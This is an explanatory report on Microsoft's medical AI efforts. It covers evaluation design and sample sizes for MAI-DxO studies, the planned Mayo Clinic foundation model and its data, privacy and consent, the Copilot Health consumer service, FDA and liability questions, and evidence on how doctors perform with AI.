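Unlike NEJM cases, clinic patients don't come with a published diagnosis, and many go home without anyone finding out for certain what they had. Brodeur and colleagues therefore waited eight weeks, after which three internists read each patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. Two of them then rated AMIE's list against that diagnosis.

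A diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 of the 98 patients. For the other 52 the diagnosis was presumptive, which usually meant the opinion of the doctor who had seen them. That doctor had often read AMIE's suggestions. Doctors who had read the transcript said in 57 percent of their surveys that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If AMIE's suggestions led a doctor to a diagnosis, the panel would find that diagnosis in the records and count AMIE as correct. AMIE did somewhat better on the presumptive cases, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and complaints that need no tests may just be easier to diagnose.

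Microsoft's design would avoid this bias if the doctors made their evaluations first, but it could introduce the opposite one. For example, a doctor might decide that a man with chest pain has pulled a muscle and send him home, while MAI-DxO suggests a mild inflammation around the heart. The man would recover in either case, so his recovery wouldn't show which diagnosis was right. But because his chart would list a pulled muscle, the doctor would be marked correct and the AI wrong.

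The researchers could reduce the problem by phoning patients a few weeks later and by hiding the first doctor's opinion from the panel as far as the records allow. They should also report results separately for patients with test-confirmed diagnoses, as Brodeur and colleagues did. Those patients will tend to be sicker than the rest, but their diagnoses will be more certain.

Triage is easier to check, because the researchers can see who needed intensive care or emergency surgery within the next day. But a patient whom the staff treat promptly may never get worse, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. A single accuracy figure would also be a poor measure. If 5 percent of the people in a waiting room are seriously ill, a system that rated everyone as non-urgent would be 95 percent accurate. The researchers need to report missed emergencies separately from false alarms and decide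 beforehand how many of each they would accept.

### How many patients would it take?

The answer depends mainly on how often the AI and the physician disagree about a patient. In this invented example, both are right about 50 percent of patients, only the AI is right about 20 percent, only the physician is right about 10 percent, and both are wrong about 20 percent. The AI's accuracy is therefore 70 percent and the physician's is 60 percent. The table shows what a study of 234 such patients would find on average.

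| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 117 patients | 47 patients |
| AI wrong | 23 patients | 47 patients |

Patients about whom both were right or both were wrong reveal nothing about which is better. The comparison comes down to the 47 and the 23. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, asks whether a split that uneven could easily have come about by chance. Write b for the share of patients about whom only the AI is right and c for the share about whom only the physician is right. The number of patients needed is then approximately

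n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.842 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² ÷ (b − c)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent level, meaning that if the two were equally good, the study would wrongly declare a difference one time in twenty. The 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With b = 0.20 and c = 0.10, this becomes

n = [1.96 × √0.30 + 0.842 × √0.29]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 233.2

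which rounds up to 234 patients.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of patients needed. If the AI assessed one group of patients and physicians assessed another, the same comparison of 70 with 60 percent would take about 710 patients. The number needed for the paired study rises quickly as the AI's lead shrinks. If the AI alone were right for 15 percent of patients instead of 20, and the physician alone were still right for 10 percent, the study would need 783.

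Some patients will also drop out. In Google's AMIE study, the researchers could analyse 98 of the 114 people who started. At that rate, Microsoft would have to start with about 270 patients to end up with 234. The AMIE study took around eight months to complete 100 chats, even though the researchers raised the payment to patients from $25 to $50. An emergency department sees far more people than one clinic, so recruitment could go faster if there are enough doctors to supervise.

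A study large enough to compare accuracy may still be too small to establish safety. Even if none of the 234 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 234 patients, that limit is about 1.3 percent.

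That is a high rate for an emergency department. Beth Israel Deaconess had around 47,000 emergency stays a year in the period MIMIC-IV-ED covers, and 1.3 percent of them would be about 600 patients. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no serious harm. By the same rule, AMIE's 100 chats without a safety stop are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Both figures would apply only to supervised conversations, because a doctor who corrects a mistake during or right after the chat prevents some of the harm an unsupervised system might cause.

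### The same hospital again

The emergency department cases in SDBench also come from Beth Israel Deaconess, since they are drawn from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of that hospital's records. The 76 charts in the o1 study and the patients who talked to AMIE came from there too. If Microsoft adds a study with patients, its evidence on ordinary emergency illness will still come from one teaching hospital.

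One advantage is that if MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on the hospital's old records but 60 percent with its patients, the researchers could rule out a change of hospital as the reason for the drop. They would still have to allow for other differences, since the records are older and probably cover sicker patients. But they would have a better chance of finding out how much of the simulated score depended on tidy information.

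A good result in Boston might not carry over to other places, even if the AI worked the same way there. A hypothetical triage system might flag 90 percent of seriously ill patients and wrongly flag 10 percent of everyone else. About 69 percent of its alarms would be correct at a hospital where one patient in five is seriously ill, but only about 32 percent would be correct where one in twenty is. Staff at the second hospital may start to ignore the alarms because about two in three are false.

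Doctors also differ from place to place, so MAI-DxO might have a larger lead over a lone doctor in a small rural hospital than over physicians at a Harvard teaching hospital. It might also do worse with patients unlike those in Boston. Unlike an emergency department, which can't choose its patients this way, AMIE's study included only people whose records listed English as their main language and who had a computer for the chat. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients.

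Microsoft therefore needs at least one other hospital, preferably one that has had no part in developing or testing the system. The UT Southwestern researchers could include a second hospital by adding records from Stanford, but a study with live patients needs staff and supervision at each site. Beth Israel Deaconess belongs to Beth Israel Lahey Health, a network that includes community hospitals, so the first additional site could be nearby. A rural hospital in another state, with few specialists, would better test whether MAI-DxO can help where doctors are scarce.

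## The Mayo Clinic model

While the Boston study will test existing software, Microsoft's project with Mayo Clinic aims to produce a new model. The partners announced it on 2 June 2026, at Microsoft's Build developer conference. They explained who will own the model and who will use it first, but gave much less detail about how they will train it and determine whether it works.

### What the partners agreed

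In Mayo Clinic's announcement, the two organisations said they would develop a frontier model for healthcare that can support "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning". They want it to combine different kinds of clinical data, and to help doctors diagnose disease earlier and tailor treatment to the patient. These aims would fit almost any medical AI. The announcement doesn't name a disease the model should detect or a score it should reach.

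Mayo is contributing its medical expertise, clinical data stripped of identifying details, and "longitudinal insights", meaning knowledge of how patients fare over the years. Microsoft is contributing AI, cloud computing and engineering. Duffy writes in the CNN report *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* that the training data will include medical records, research and the expertise of Mayo's clinicians. The University of Georgia's *Healthcare AI moves into clinical practice* also lists medical images, but the partners mentioned only "diverse clinical data".

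Mayo will own the model, and its clinicians will use it first. Microsoft plans to offer it to other organisations through Azure Foundry, a cloud service that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, that will happen "once validated". The company doesn't say who will validate the model or what result would count as a pass. Both partners stand to gain from a release, so a third party's evaluation would be more convincing than their own.

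Owning the model should let Mayo decide who may use it and for what, which a hospital that rents a model can't do. But the announcement leaves out some terms that would show how much control Mayo has in practice, such as whether Microsoft may reuse the training methods or the clinicians' feedback in its own models, and what happens if the partnership ends. According to Quartz (2026), neither side would reveal how much money it is investing, though Suleyman told CNN they had made "very material, long-term commitments to one another".

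### "Many years" or 2027?

The June announcement gave no dates. Suleyman told CNN at the time that it would take "many years" to make the model accurate enough for high-stakes health questions and for consumers. In October, however, he told TechCrunch that Microsoft was training the model with Mayo and planned to release it in 2027. Сизов reports that Suleyman expected the model to let Microsoft take enormous steps forward.

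Both statements could be true if the 2027 release is only for clinicians or software developers. Duffy describes a gradual expansion in which Mayo's professionals would first check the model's accuracy. It might then be used in tools for clinicians at Mayo's hospitals and, under licence, at others. The partners also hope to build an assistant for Mayo's patient portal that could explain a diagnosis or the likely next steps in a patient's care. Сизов doesn't report who would receive the 2027 release, so the model may not be ready to advise patients by then.

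In November 2026 Mayo Clinic Platform, which makes Mayo's data and software available to others, launched an AI tool that is easy to confuse with the Microsoft model. *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) describes a chatbot that draws on Mayo's medical knowledge base to answer clinicians' questions in more than 35 specialties. The chatbot works inside clinicians' patient-record software and includes 22 calculators, according to *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties* (Pennic, 2026). About two weeks before the launch, Suleyman had described the Microsoft model as still in training, so the chatbot is almost certainly a separate product. No test results for the Microsoft model had appeared by early December.

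### Training a model and directing one

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it predicts, while MAI-DxO leaves them unchanged. A model trained on the records of patients who took a certain drug might therefore learn that the drug can damage the liver, even if no published source had mentioned it.

Training a model takes a long time, and the result goes out of date. Microsoft can connect MAI-DxO to a better model as soon as one is released, whereas the Mayo model could take a year or two to build and then be worse than the general-purpose models of the day. This risk is serious, because in the *Science* study the strength of the underlying model mattered more than the medical software around it. The Mayo model will have to learn things from Mayo's records that a stronger general-purpose model couldn't work out from published medicine.

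Microsoft could also combine the two approaches by running MAI-DxO's panel on the Mayo model. Suleyman described MAI-DxO to TechCrunch as part of the infrastructure the company is building for healthcare, but the partners haven't announced such a combination.

Other companies are training medical models too. Hughes (2026) reported in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* on 3 December that Google had launched MedGemma 2, which it trained to interpret health records and medical literature. Developers can build clinical tools on it, so Mayo and Microsoft will need to show that their model outperforms one already available to everybody.

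### From patient records to a model

Suleyman calls the planned system a foundation model. *Understanding the Role Foundation Models Play in Healthcare*, a primer by Cerrato and Halamka for Mayo Clinic Platform, explains the term. A foundation model learns from a large body of data and can then do many different tasks, unlike a program built only to read heart tracings. The table separates what the partners have confirmed about making their model from what developers usually do.

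| Step | Confirmed by the partners | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | They are developing a model specifically for healthcare | Begin with an existing general model |
| Data | Mayo supplies de-identified clinical data | Arrange each patient's notes, results and images by date |
| Training on records | Work on training had begun by October 2026 | Have the model predict the next entry in each record |
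| Expert feedback | Clinicians' expertise will go into the model | Clinicians write sample answers and rank the model's own |
| Testing | Mayo's professionals will check its accuracy | Withhold some patients from training and test on them |
| Use | Mayo will keep testing and refining it in its own clinics | Fix each version before measuring it |

Starting from a general model saves the effort of teaching English and basic biology from hospital notes. MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft reasoning model, would be an obvious candidate, but the partners haven't named a starting model in their statements.

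To train the model, engineers can turn each record into a sequence of entries. An invented example is tiredness, low iron, iron tablets, still tired, colonoscopy, bowel tumour. The model is given the first few entries and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the entry that did come next. If it gave the colonoscopy 5 percent, the penalty is 3.0. At 20 percent, the penalty would be 1.6. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty. After billions of such adjustments, the model should be fairly good at predicting how a record continues.

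Suleyman hopes to forecast how a patient's record will develop, and this method suits that goal well. But a record reflects doctors' decisions as well as the patient's illness. The next entry may be a scan because the patient is getting worse, or because that department scans everyone on the third day. A model can predict both scans correctly, but it learns nothing about the disease from the routine one.

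To process images, a language model needs an extra component that converts an X-ray or a tissue slide into numbers. Engineers usually train this component on images paired with specialists' reports on them.

A model that can continue a record still needs training to answer a worried patient or a busy doctor well. Clinicians write examples of good answers and rank several of the model's attempts at the same question, and engineers train the model to give more answers like the ones ranked highly. This can teach the model to admit uncertainty or tell someone to go to hospital, but it also teaches the model to agree with the clinicians even when they are wrong. To outperform them, the model would have to learn from what happened to patients afterwards.

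The engineers should test the model on patients whose records are entirely absent from the training data. If a woman's first three visits are in the training data and her fourth is in the test, the model may rely on features specific to her rather than signs of her disease. A harder test would withhold a whole site. Mayo has large campuses in Minnesota, Arizona and Florida, so the partners could train on two and test on the third, though this would still only test the model within Mayo.

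The plan to keep refining the model while it is in use makes it harder to evaluate. Each update produces a slightly different model, so an accuracy figure from March may not hold in June. Doctors who take the model's advice will write its suggestions into their patients' records. If those records go back into training, they will reinforce the model's suggestions even when they were wrong. The engineers could limit this by marking the entries that the model influenced and by giving more weight to diagnoses that a biopsy or surgery has confirmed.

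### What Mayo's records could add

A published case usually ends soon after the diagnosis, but a patient's record may continue for decades. In an account of a summit on healthcare AI, Mayo Clinic described care as a sequence of connected decisions and gave the example of a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Patients with a new stent take drugs to prevent clots, but the drugs also make bleeding more likely. The right time to change or stop them depends on the patient. Doctors can't work that out from one published case, but the records of thousands of patients who stopped at different times might help.

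The records also contain uneventful cases that journals have no reason to publish, such as headaches that went away and normal scans. The 2025 NEJM cases included no healthy patients, but complete records would give a model training examples of many people who turned out to have nothing serious.

In an essay for the Milken Institute, Mayo described a de-identified dataset covering 13 million people and said it had digitised 20 million pathology slides. The partners haven't disclosed how much of this data will go into the model.

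Even 13 million records can't show what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Suppose doctors tend to stop the clot-preventing drugs early in frail patients. More of those patients will die, partly because they are frail, and a model could wrongly attribute their deaths to stopping early. Researchers can adjust for frailty if somebody recorded it, but a doctor may have acted on a patient's pallor or unsteady walk without writing it down. The model's training data on treatments should therefore include randomised trials as well as Mayo's records.

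### What they could distort

Mayo's essay described the 13 million as people "with serious and complex disease". Many patients travel to Mayo because their own doctors could not diagnose them, or because they need an operation that few surgeons perform. Their records are excellent for learning about rare diseases but poor for estimating how common those diseases are.

A hypothetical AI warning flags 90 percent of people who have amyloidosis of the heart, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle and stiffens it. It also wrongly flags 4 percent of people who don't have the disease. In a referral clinic, 10 percent of the heart patients assessed have the disease, compared with 0.5 percent in a family practice.

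| | Referral clinic | Family practice |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 50 |
| Correct warnings | 900 | 45 |
| False warnings | 360 | 398 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 71% | 10% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, the chance that a person who gets a warning has the disease. It is the number of correct warnings divided by all warnings, so in the family practice it is 45 ÷ (45 + 398), or about 10%. As with the triage alarms in the Boston example, the AI works equally well in both places. But a doctor at the referral clinic could reasonably order further heart tests after every warning, while if the family doctor did the same, about nine out of ten of the patients tested would not have the disease.

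Engineers can correct for this if the model produces a probability and they know how common the disease is locally. In this example, a warning multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90 ÷ 0.04, or 22.5. The odds before the warning are 1 to 9 at the clinic and 1 to 199 in the family practice, so the correction gives the same 71 and 10 percent. It is much harder to apply to a language model that writes a paragraph of advice, because what the model learned about how common diseases are is spread across all its parameters. One remedy is to tell the model where the patient is and test whether its suggestions change enough. Mayo also runs smaller community hospitals in the Midwest, and adding their records would make the training data more typical.

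Referral patients also leave gaps in the record. Someone may fly in, get a diagnosis and go home for treatment at another hospital. If that patient dies a year later, Mayo's record may stop, just as it would if the patient had recovered. The model would then learn least about outcomes for people who live far away.

Mayo's local habits are another source of error. Its doctors can get a specialist's opinion or an advanced scan quickly, and their records reflect this. A model trained on those records may recommend a scan that a rural hospital can't provide for three weeks, whereas a doctor there would sensibly treat the patient first and watch what happens. This matters if Microsoft wants to use the model to spread expertise to places without specialists. The partners should test the model in some of these hospitals before selling it to them.

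### Mayo's other partners

Mayo had worked with several technology companies before this deal. In 2019 it launched Mayo Clinic Platform and began a ten-year partnership with Google, which it chose as its cloud provider. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM24* (2024) covered a later agreement to build a foundation model with Cerebras Systems, which makes computers for training AI. In January 2025 Mayo announced a project with Microsoft Research on models that combine chest X-rays with text, partly to draft radiology reports.

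The Cerebras project is the closest precedent for training on Mayo's data. Cerebras' *Mayo Clinic genomic foundation model* describes a model with one billion parameters. Its developers combined a public reference genome with data on Mayo patients' exomes, the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Their first target was rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints and doctors often try several drugs before one works. Mayo Clinic reported early promise in identifying which patients would respond to treatment. Predicting treatment response is a much narrower task than supporting all of clinical reasoning, and the results are easier to check.

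Other projects deal with how the hospital runs. *Opmed and Mayo Clinic Unveil Multimodal AI Platform at ACC.26* (Pennic, 2026) describes software for planning heart operations that its developers say halves scheduling errors. By the time of the Milken essay, Mayo's clinicians had access to more than 300 algorithms, including over 90 that use machine learning, and Duffy mentions models for detecting heart disease and diagnosing pancreatic cancer. This experience is a good reason to take the Microsoft project seriously, since many hospitals have never deployed a model of their own.

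Mayo's chief AI officer said that maintaining clinical AI was costing far more than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). The new model will also need upkeep as drugs and guidelines change, and the partners haven't said which of them will pay for it.

Microsoft may not have Mayo's data to itself. Mayo wrote in the essay that all its Platform partners could use the dataset of 13 million for their own work, and the June announcement doesn't mention exclusive rights. Another company might be able to train a rival model on much of the same material, though perhaps without the same help from Mayo's doctors.

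### Consent, privacy and money

Under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, a hospital may share properly de-identified records without asking the patients. The June announcement doesn't mention consent. A patient who would gladly help medical research might feel differently about helping to build a product that Microsoft distributes, even if the records are de-identified. Mayo could address this concern by telling patients plainly about the project and letting them withdraw their records before training. Withdrawing them afterwards is much harder, because engineers can't easily remove one person's influence from a trained model.

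The partners' main assurance on privacy is that the data are de-identified. The risk of re-identification depends on what information remains in the records. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly anonymous set of hospital records by matching his birth date, sex and postcode to the voter roll. HIPAA now lets hospitals de-identify data either by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than a year, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

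The first route would destroy much of the value of Mayo's records, since a model can't learn how an illness unfolds if it sees only the year of each event. Hospitals can instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals, and then rely on an expert's certificate. Mayo called its dataset "certified" in the Milken essay, which suggests that it took the second route. But Mayo's patients are hard to anonymise. Someone who has a disease that affects 200 people in the country and had a rare operation at the age of 34 may be recognisable without a name or a date.

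Training adds the risk that a model will memorise parts of a record and repeat them to a stranger. Engineers can check for this by planting invented records in the training data, then trying to get the model to complete them. If it can reproduce invented records, it may be able to reproduce real ones too. The partners could publish the results without revealing anything about their patients.

Mayo and Microsoft present Mayo's ownership of the model as a sign of their commitment to patient trust and responsible stewardship of data. Farrugia has said he will measure success by patients' outcomes rather than financial returns. He acknowledged to CNN that there are "valid concerns" about AI, but argued that people should embrace it because the need for better healthcare is so great. Mayo is a nonprofit, and licence fees could pay for care and research. Still, both organisations could earn money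 from a model built on patients' records, and they haven't announced any plan to share the proceeds with those patients.

Suleyman and King have been through a similar dispute before. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The regulator did not rule against DeepMind. Those records were identifiable, so Mayo's patients are formally better protected. But the regulator also objected that the Royal Free's patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. Many of Mayo's patients could raise the same objection unless Mayo tells them how their records are being used.

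## How the technology could reach patients

The Mayo model is still in training, and neither doctors nor patients can use MAI-DxO as a product. Microsoft AI said in June 2026 that the system's results came from "research settings". Researchers can use the benchmark, but by early December Microsoft had not announced a release of MAI-DxO. The first patients to talk to it will probably be those who join the Boston study.

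### Three uses

People discussing medical superintelligence tend to treat three uses of the technology as one. A doctor could ask it for a second opinion, it could interview patients before the doctor does, or it could advise people with no doctor involved.

| Use | Who decides | Who checks the AI | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The doctor | The doctor, who has seen the patient | Mainly the doctor and the hospital |
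| Interview before the visit | The doctor, starting from the AI's summary | The doctor, if there is time to ask again | The doctor and the hospital, perhaps the developer |
| Advice to consumers | The patient | Nobody, unless the patient consults a professional | Unsettled |

The Mayo Clinic Platform chatbot that Vaidya and Hughes described is a tool of the first kind. The doctor has already met the patient and can reject an answer that doesn't fit, but also chooses what to type in. In the scurvy case, a doctor who didn't mention the gastric bypass would have left out one of the best clues. A high score on SDBench, where the AI gathers its own information, wouldn't have made up for the omission.

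An AI that interviews the patient first avoids this problem but creates another. A doctor can check a statement in the AI's summary by asking the patient about it, but will find it much harder to notice a question the AI never asked. If the summary describes heartburn in convincing detail, the doctor may also ask less about the heart. The Boston study won't expose patients to this risk in the same way, because those who consent will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their standard care, according to Сизов.

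When the technology advises consumers directly, patients often have to decide whether to see a doctor. If they wrongly decide not to, there may be no one else to catch the mistake.

### Copilot Health

Microsoft already has a product of the third kind, called Copilot Health. The company announced it on 12 March and opened a waiting list (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Copilot Health*). By June, Microsoft had opened a preview to people in the United States who subscribe to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium. Only adults can use it, through a website, a Windows app or an iPhone app, and there is no Android version yet (Microsoft support page, *About Copilot Health*). Competitors include OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and a service from Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

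Users can ask what their symptoms or laboratory results might mean, or what kind of care to look for. The service can also search for doctors by specialty, location, language and insurance. If users agree, it reads their visit summaries, medication lists and test results through HealthEx, a company whose network covers more than 50,000 American hospitals and other providers. It can also read laboratory results from the testing company Function and data from over 50 wearable devices.

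Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers* describes a demonstration with an invented user named Margaret, who has diabetes and a history of high blood pressure. When she asked about her sleep, Copilot Health found from her wearable data that she was getting too little deep sleep, mentioned the possible risk to her heart, and asked when the problem began.

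A busy doctor probably wouldn't have looked at months of sleep data. But The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* reports that doctors who spoke to the *New York Times* worried such tools would send people to clinics over meaningless patterns. They have reason to worry. If a device tracks 20 unrelated measures, and each looks abnormal in 5 percent of healthy people, a healthy user has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one abnormal reading. The software therefore has to be good at ignoring meaningless readings, which SDBench barely tests.

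The same doctors were concerned about privacy. Microsoft points out that HIPAA, which governs Mayo's records, does not apply to most consumer wellness products. Users therefore depend largely on the company's promises, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks them. Microsoft promises not to sell people's health data, use it for advertising or train AI on it. It keeps conversations for 18 months unless the user deletes them, and doesn't store connected records.

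The promise not to train on users' conversations is good for users, but it limits Suleyman's flywheel, in which Microsoft improves a model by learning from its use. Engineers can still act on complaints, but they lose millions of conversations as training data.

Microsoft says that Copilot Health is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and does not replace professional advice. Yet Gross and colleagues present the MAI-DxO research as a step towards giving users "trusted access to medical superintelligence". They promise to release features based on it only after "rigorous clinical evaluations" and with clear labels. They don't say who will do the evaluations or whether Microsoft will publish the results. Microsoft also expects the Mayo model to improve the service.

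Neither plan means MAI-DxO is running inside Copilot Health now. Adding it would take more than a software update, because MAI-DxO works by ordering tests and then committing to a diagnosis. Someone at home can't order a biopsy, and Microsoft says Copilot Health isn't for diagnosis. Changing that purpose would also change how American regulators treat the product.

### When software becomes a medical device

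In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or published research.
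3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

A Mayo Clinic model that finds pancreatic cancer fails the first condition for the exemption because it analyzes CT scans. The magazine Reason reports that the model found the cancer 475 days before clinicians did, on average. MAI-DxO currently meets the condition because it reads written reports of scans. If Microsoft adds images, as the researchers hope, the system will lose the exemption.

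The FDA reissued its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific diagnosis or treatment, rather than a list of options, generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

MAI-DxO ends each case with one diagnosis, so this could help Microsoft when the evidence is conclusive. In an uncertain case, several diagnoses may be reasonable, and a single answer would still be a problem. Microsoft could instead show doctors the three conditions that Dr. Hypothesis keeps on its list, with the evidence for each. That would fit the exemption better and probably be more useful to doctors.

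The panel's debate gives a doctor something to review, but a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The doctor can still check those reasons. If the AI suggests scurvy because of bleeding gums and a gastric bypass, the doctor can check both facts and their link to scurvy without knowing how the model works. Long arguments about rare diseases are harder to check, since a generalist may not know enough to spot a flaw.

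The FDA doesn't expect professionals to be able to review a recommendation independently when a decision is critical and urgent, so a triage tool like the one Microsoft plans to study in Boston would very likely count as a medical device if the company sold it. Research on unapproved devices falls under separate rules, and Microsoft can run the study before seeking permission to sell anything.

Software for patients doesn't qualify for the exemption, because Congress limited it to software for health professionals. The reasoning is that a doctor who reads "bleeding gums and a gastric bypass suggest scurvy" can judge whether the conclusion follows, but most patients can't, even when the explanation is clear. The same answer from the same model can therefore be exempt when the software is for doctors but regulated when it is for patients.

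Two other policies allow for consumer products. Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against some low-risk tools, including symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor.

Microsoft describes Copilot Health as a wellness product. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm with a large healthcare practice, noted that Microsoft was quick to say the product was not a diagnostic tool. That disclaimer helps the company, but the FDA can also consider how a firm promotes a product. A service that explains what a person's symptoms and test results might mean is closer to diagnosis than a step counter is. If Microsoft advertised Copilot Health as access to medical superintelligence, the disclaimer would be harder to believe.

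Being regulated as a medical device wouldn't keep the technology off the market. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, and developers can ask it to approve a plan for future changes in advance, which would suit a model that Mayo intends to keep refining. But Microsoft would have to provide evidence that the technology is safe and effective for a stated use, and "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning" would be difficult to test. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, listed regulatory pathways among Microsoft's next steps when it covered the 2025 results. Microsoft has not announced a regulatory application since.

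States have begun making their own rules, so far mostly about mental health. Nevada bans AI systems from providing professional mental health care, Reason reports, and Illinois bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. A state that applied the Illinois approach to diagnosis would permit second opinions from AI but forbid much of what Microsoft hopes to do later.

### Who answers for a mistake

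When a patient sues for malpractice, an American court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Having followed an AI's advice is a poor defence, particularly if the software qualified for the exemption because the doctor could check it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, recommended in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI.

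This arrangement makes sense while doctors are at least as good as the tool, but less so if the AI is right far more often than they are. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong suggestion or for overruling a correct one. The safest course would be to write down a reason either way, which takes time that the AI was supposed to save.

Hospitals can be liable for their employees' mistakes and for choosing or maintaining a tool badly. A patient might also sue the developer for selling a defective product, but American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. Mayo will own its model and Microsoft will distribute it, so a patient harmed by the model at another hospital could blame the clinician, the hospital, Mayo and Microsoft. The June announcement doesn't cover how the partners would divide the cost.

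When an app advises patients directly, there may be no doctor to sue. Suppose a Microsoft app tells a man that his chest pain is probably indigestion, and he stays home and dies of a heart attack. His family would have to show that the advice was defective, that he relied on it, and that going to hospital would have saved him. Microsoft would cite its disclaimer. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties later agreed to settle, leaving open the wider question of whether product liability law applies to chatbots.

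### Do doctors do better with AI?

The case for keeping a doctor in charge would be strongest if doctors and AI together did better than either alone. Most studies can't show this because they only compare doctors with AI. Reason gives an example from April's *Science* paper, in which OpenAI's o1 averaged 89 percent on five cases about what to do next and doctors averaged 34 percent. Those figures don't show how a doctor using o1 would have scored.

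In the older experiments by Goh and colleagues and by McDuff and colleagues, doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. A more recent trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), changed how they worked together. It randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI.

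The gain was seven to ten points, far more than in the 2024 study by Goh and colleagues. The arrangement seems to matter a great deal, but the doctors still didn't improve on the AI.

Doctors could in principle improve on an AI's results even if they were less accurate than the AI overall. If an AI is right about 85 of 100 patients, a doctor who corrects six of its 15 errors and wrongly overrules three of its correct answers raises the total to 88. A doctor who corrects the same six errors but wrongly overrules twelve correct answers lowers the total to 79. The result depends on whether the doctor can tell when to distrust the AI, a skill medical schools have had little reason to teach until now.

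Doctors can also trust the AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received ChatGPT's normal advice on six written cases, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Good models make serious errors in far fewer than half of cases, so the average harm in a clinic should be smaller. But a doctor who has seen the AI be right 200 times in a row may be even less likely to question it the next time.

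Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or workload may also have changed. If the effect is real, it undermines the idea of the doctor as a safety check, because doctors would be getting worse at checking.

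The most encouraging evidence comes from ordinary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. An OpenAI model read the notes in the background and interrupted the clinician only if it detected a likely problem. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study, which did not test the AI working alone. For most hospitals, the practical question is whether AI can make clinicians better, and this study shows that it can.

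The evidence is worse for consumers. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details or didn't pick out the right suggestion. The three models are old now, and a service that reads medical records and asks follow-up questions could avoid some of these failures. Microsoft should test Copilot Health with ordinary people in the same way.

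### Assistant or replacement?

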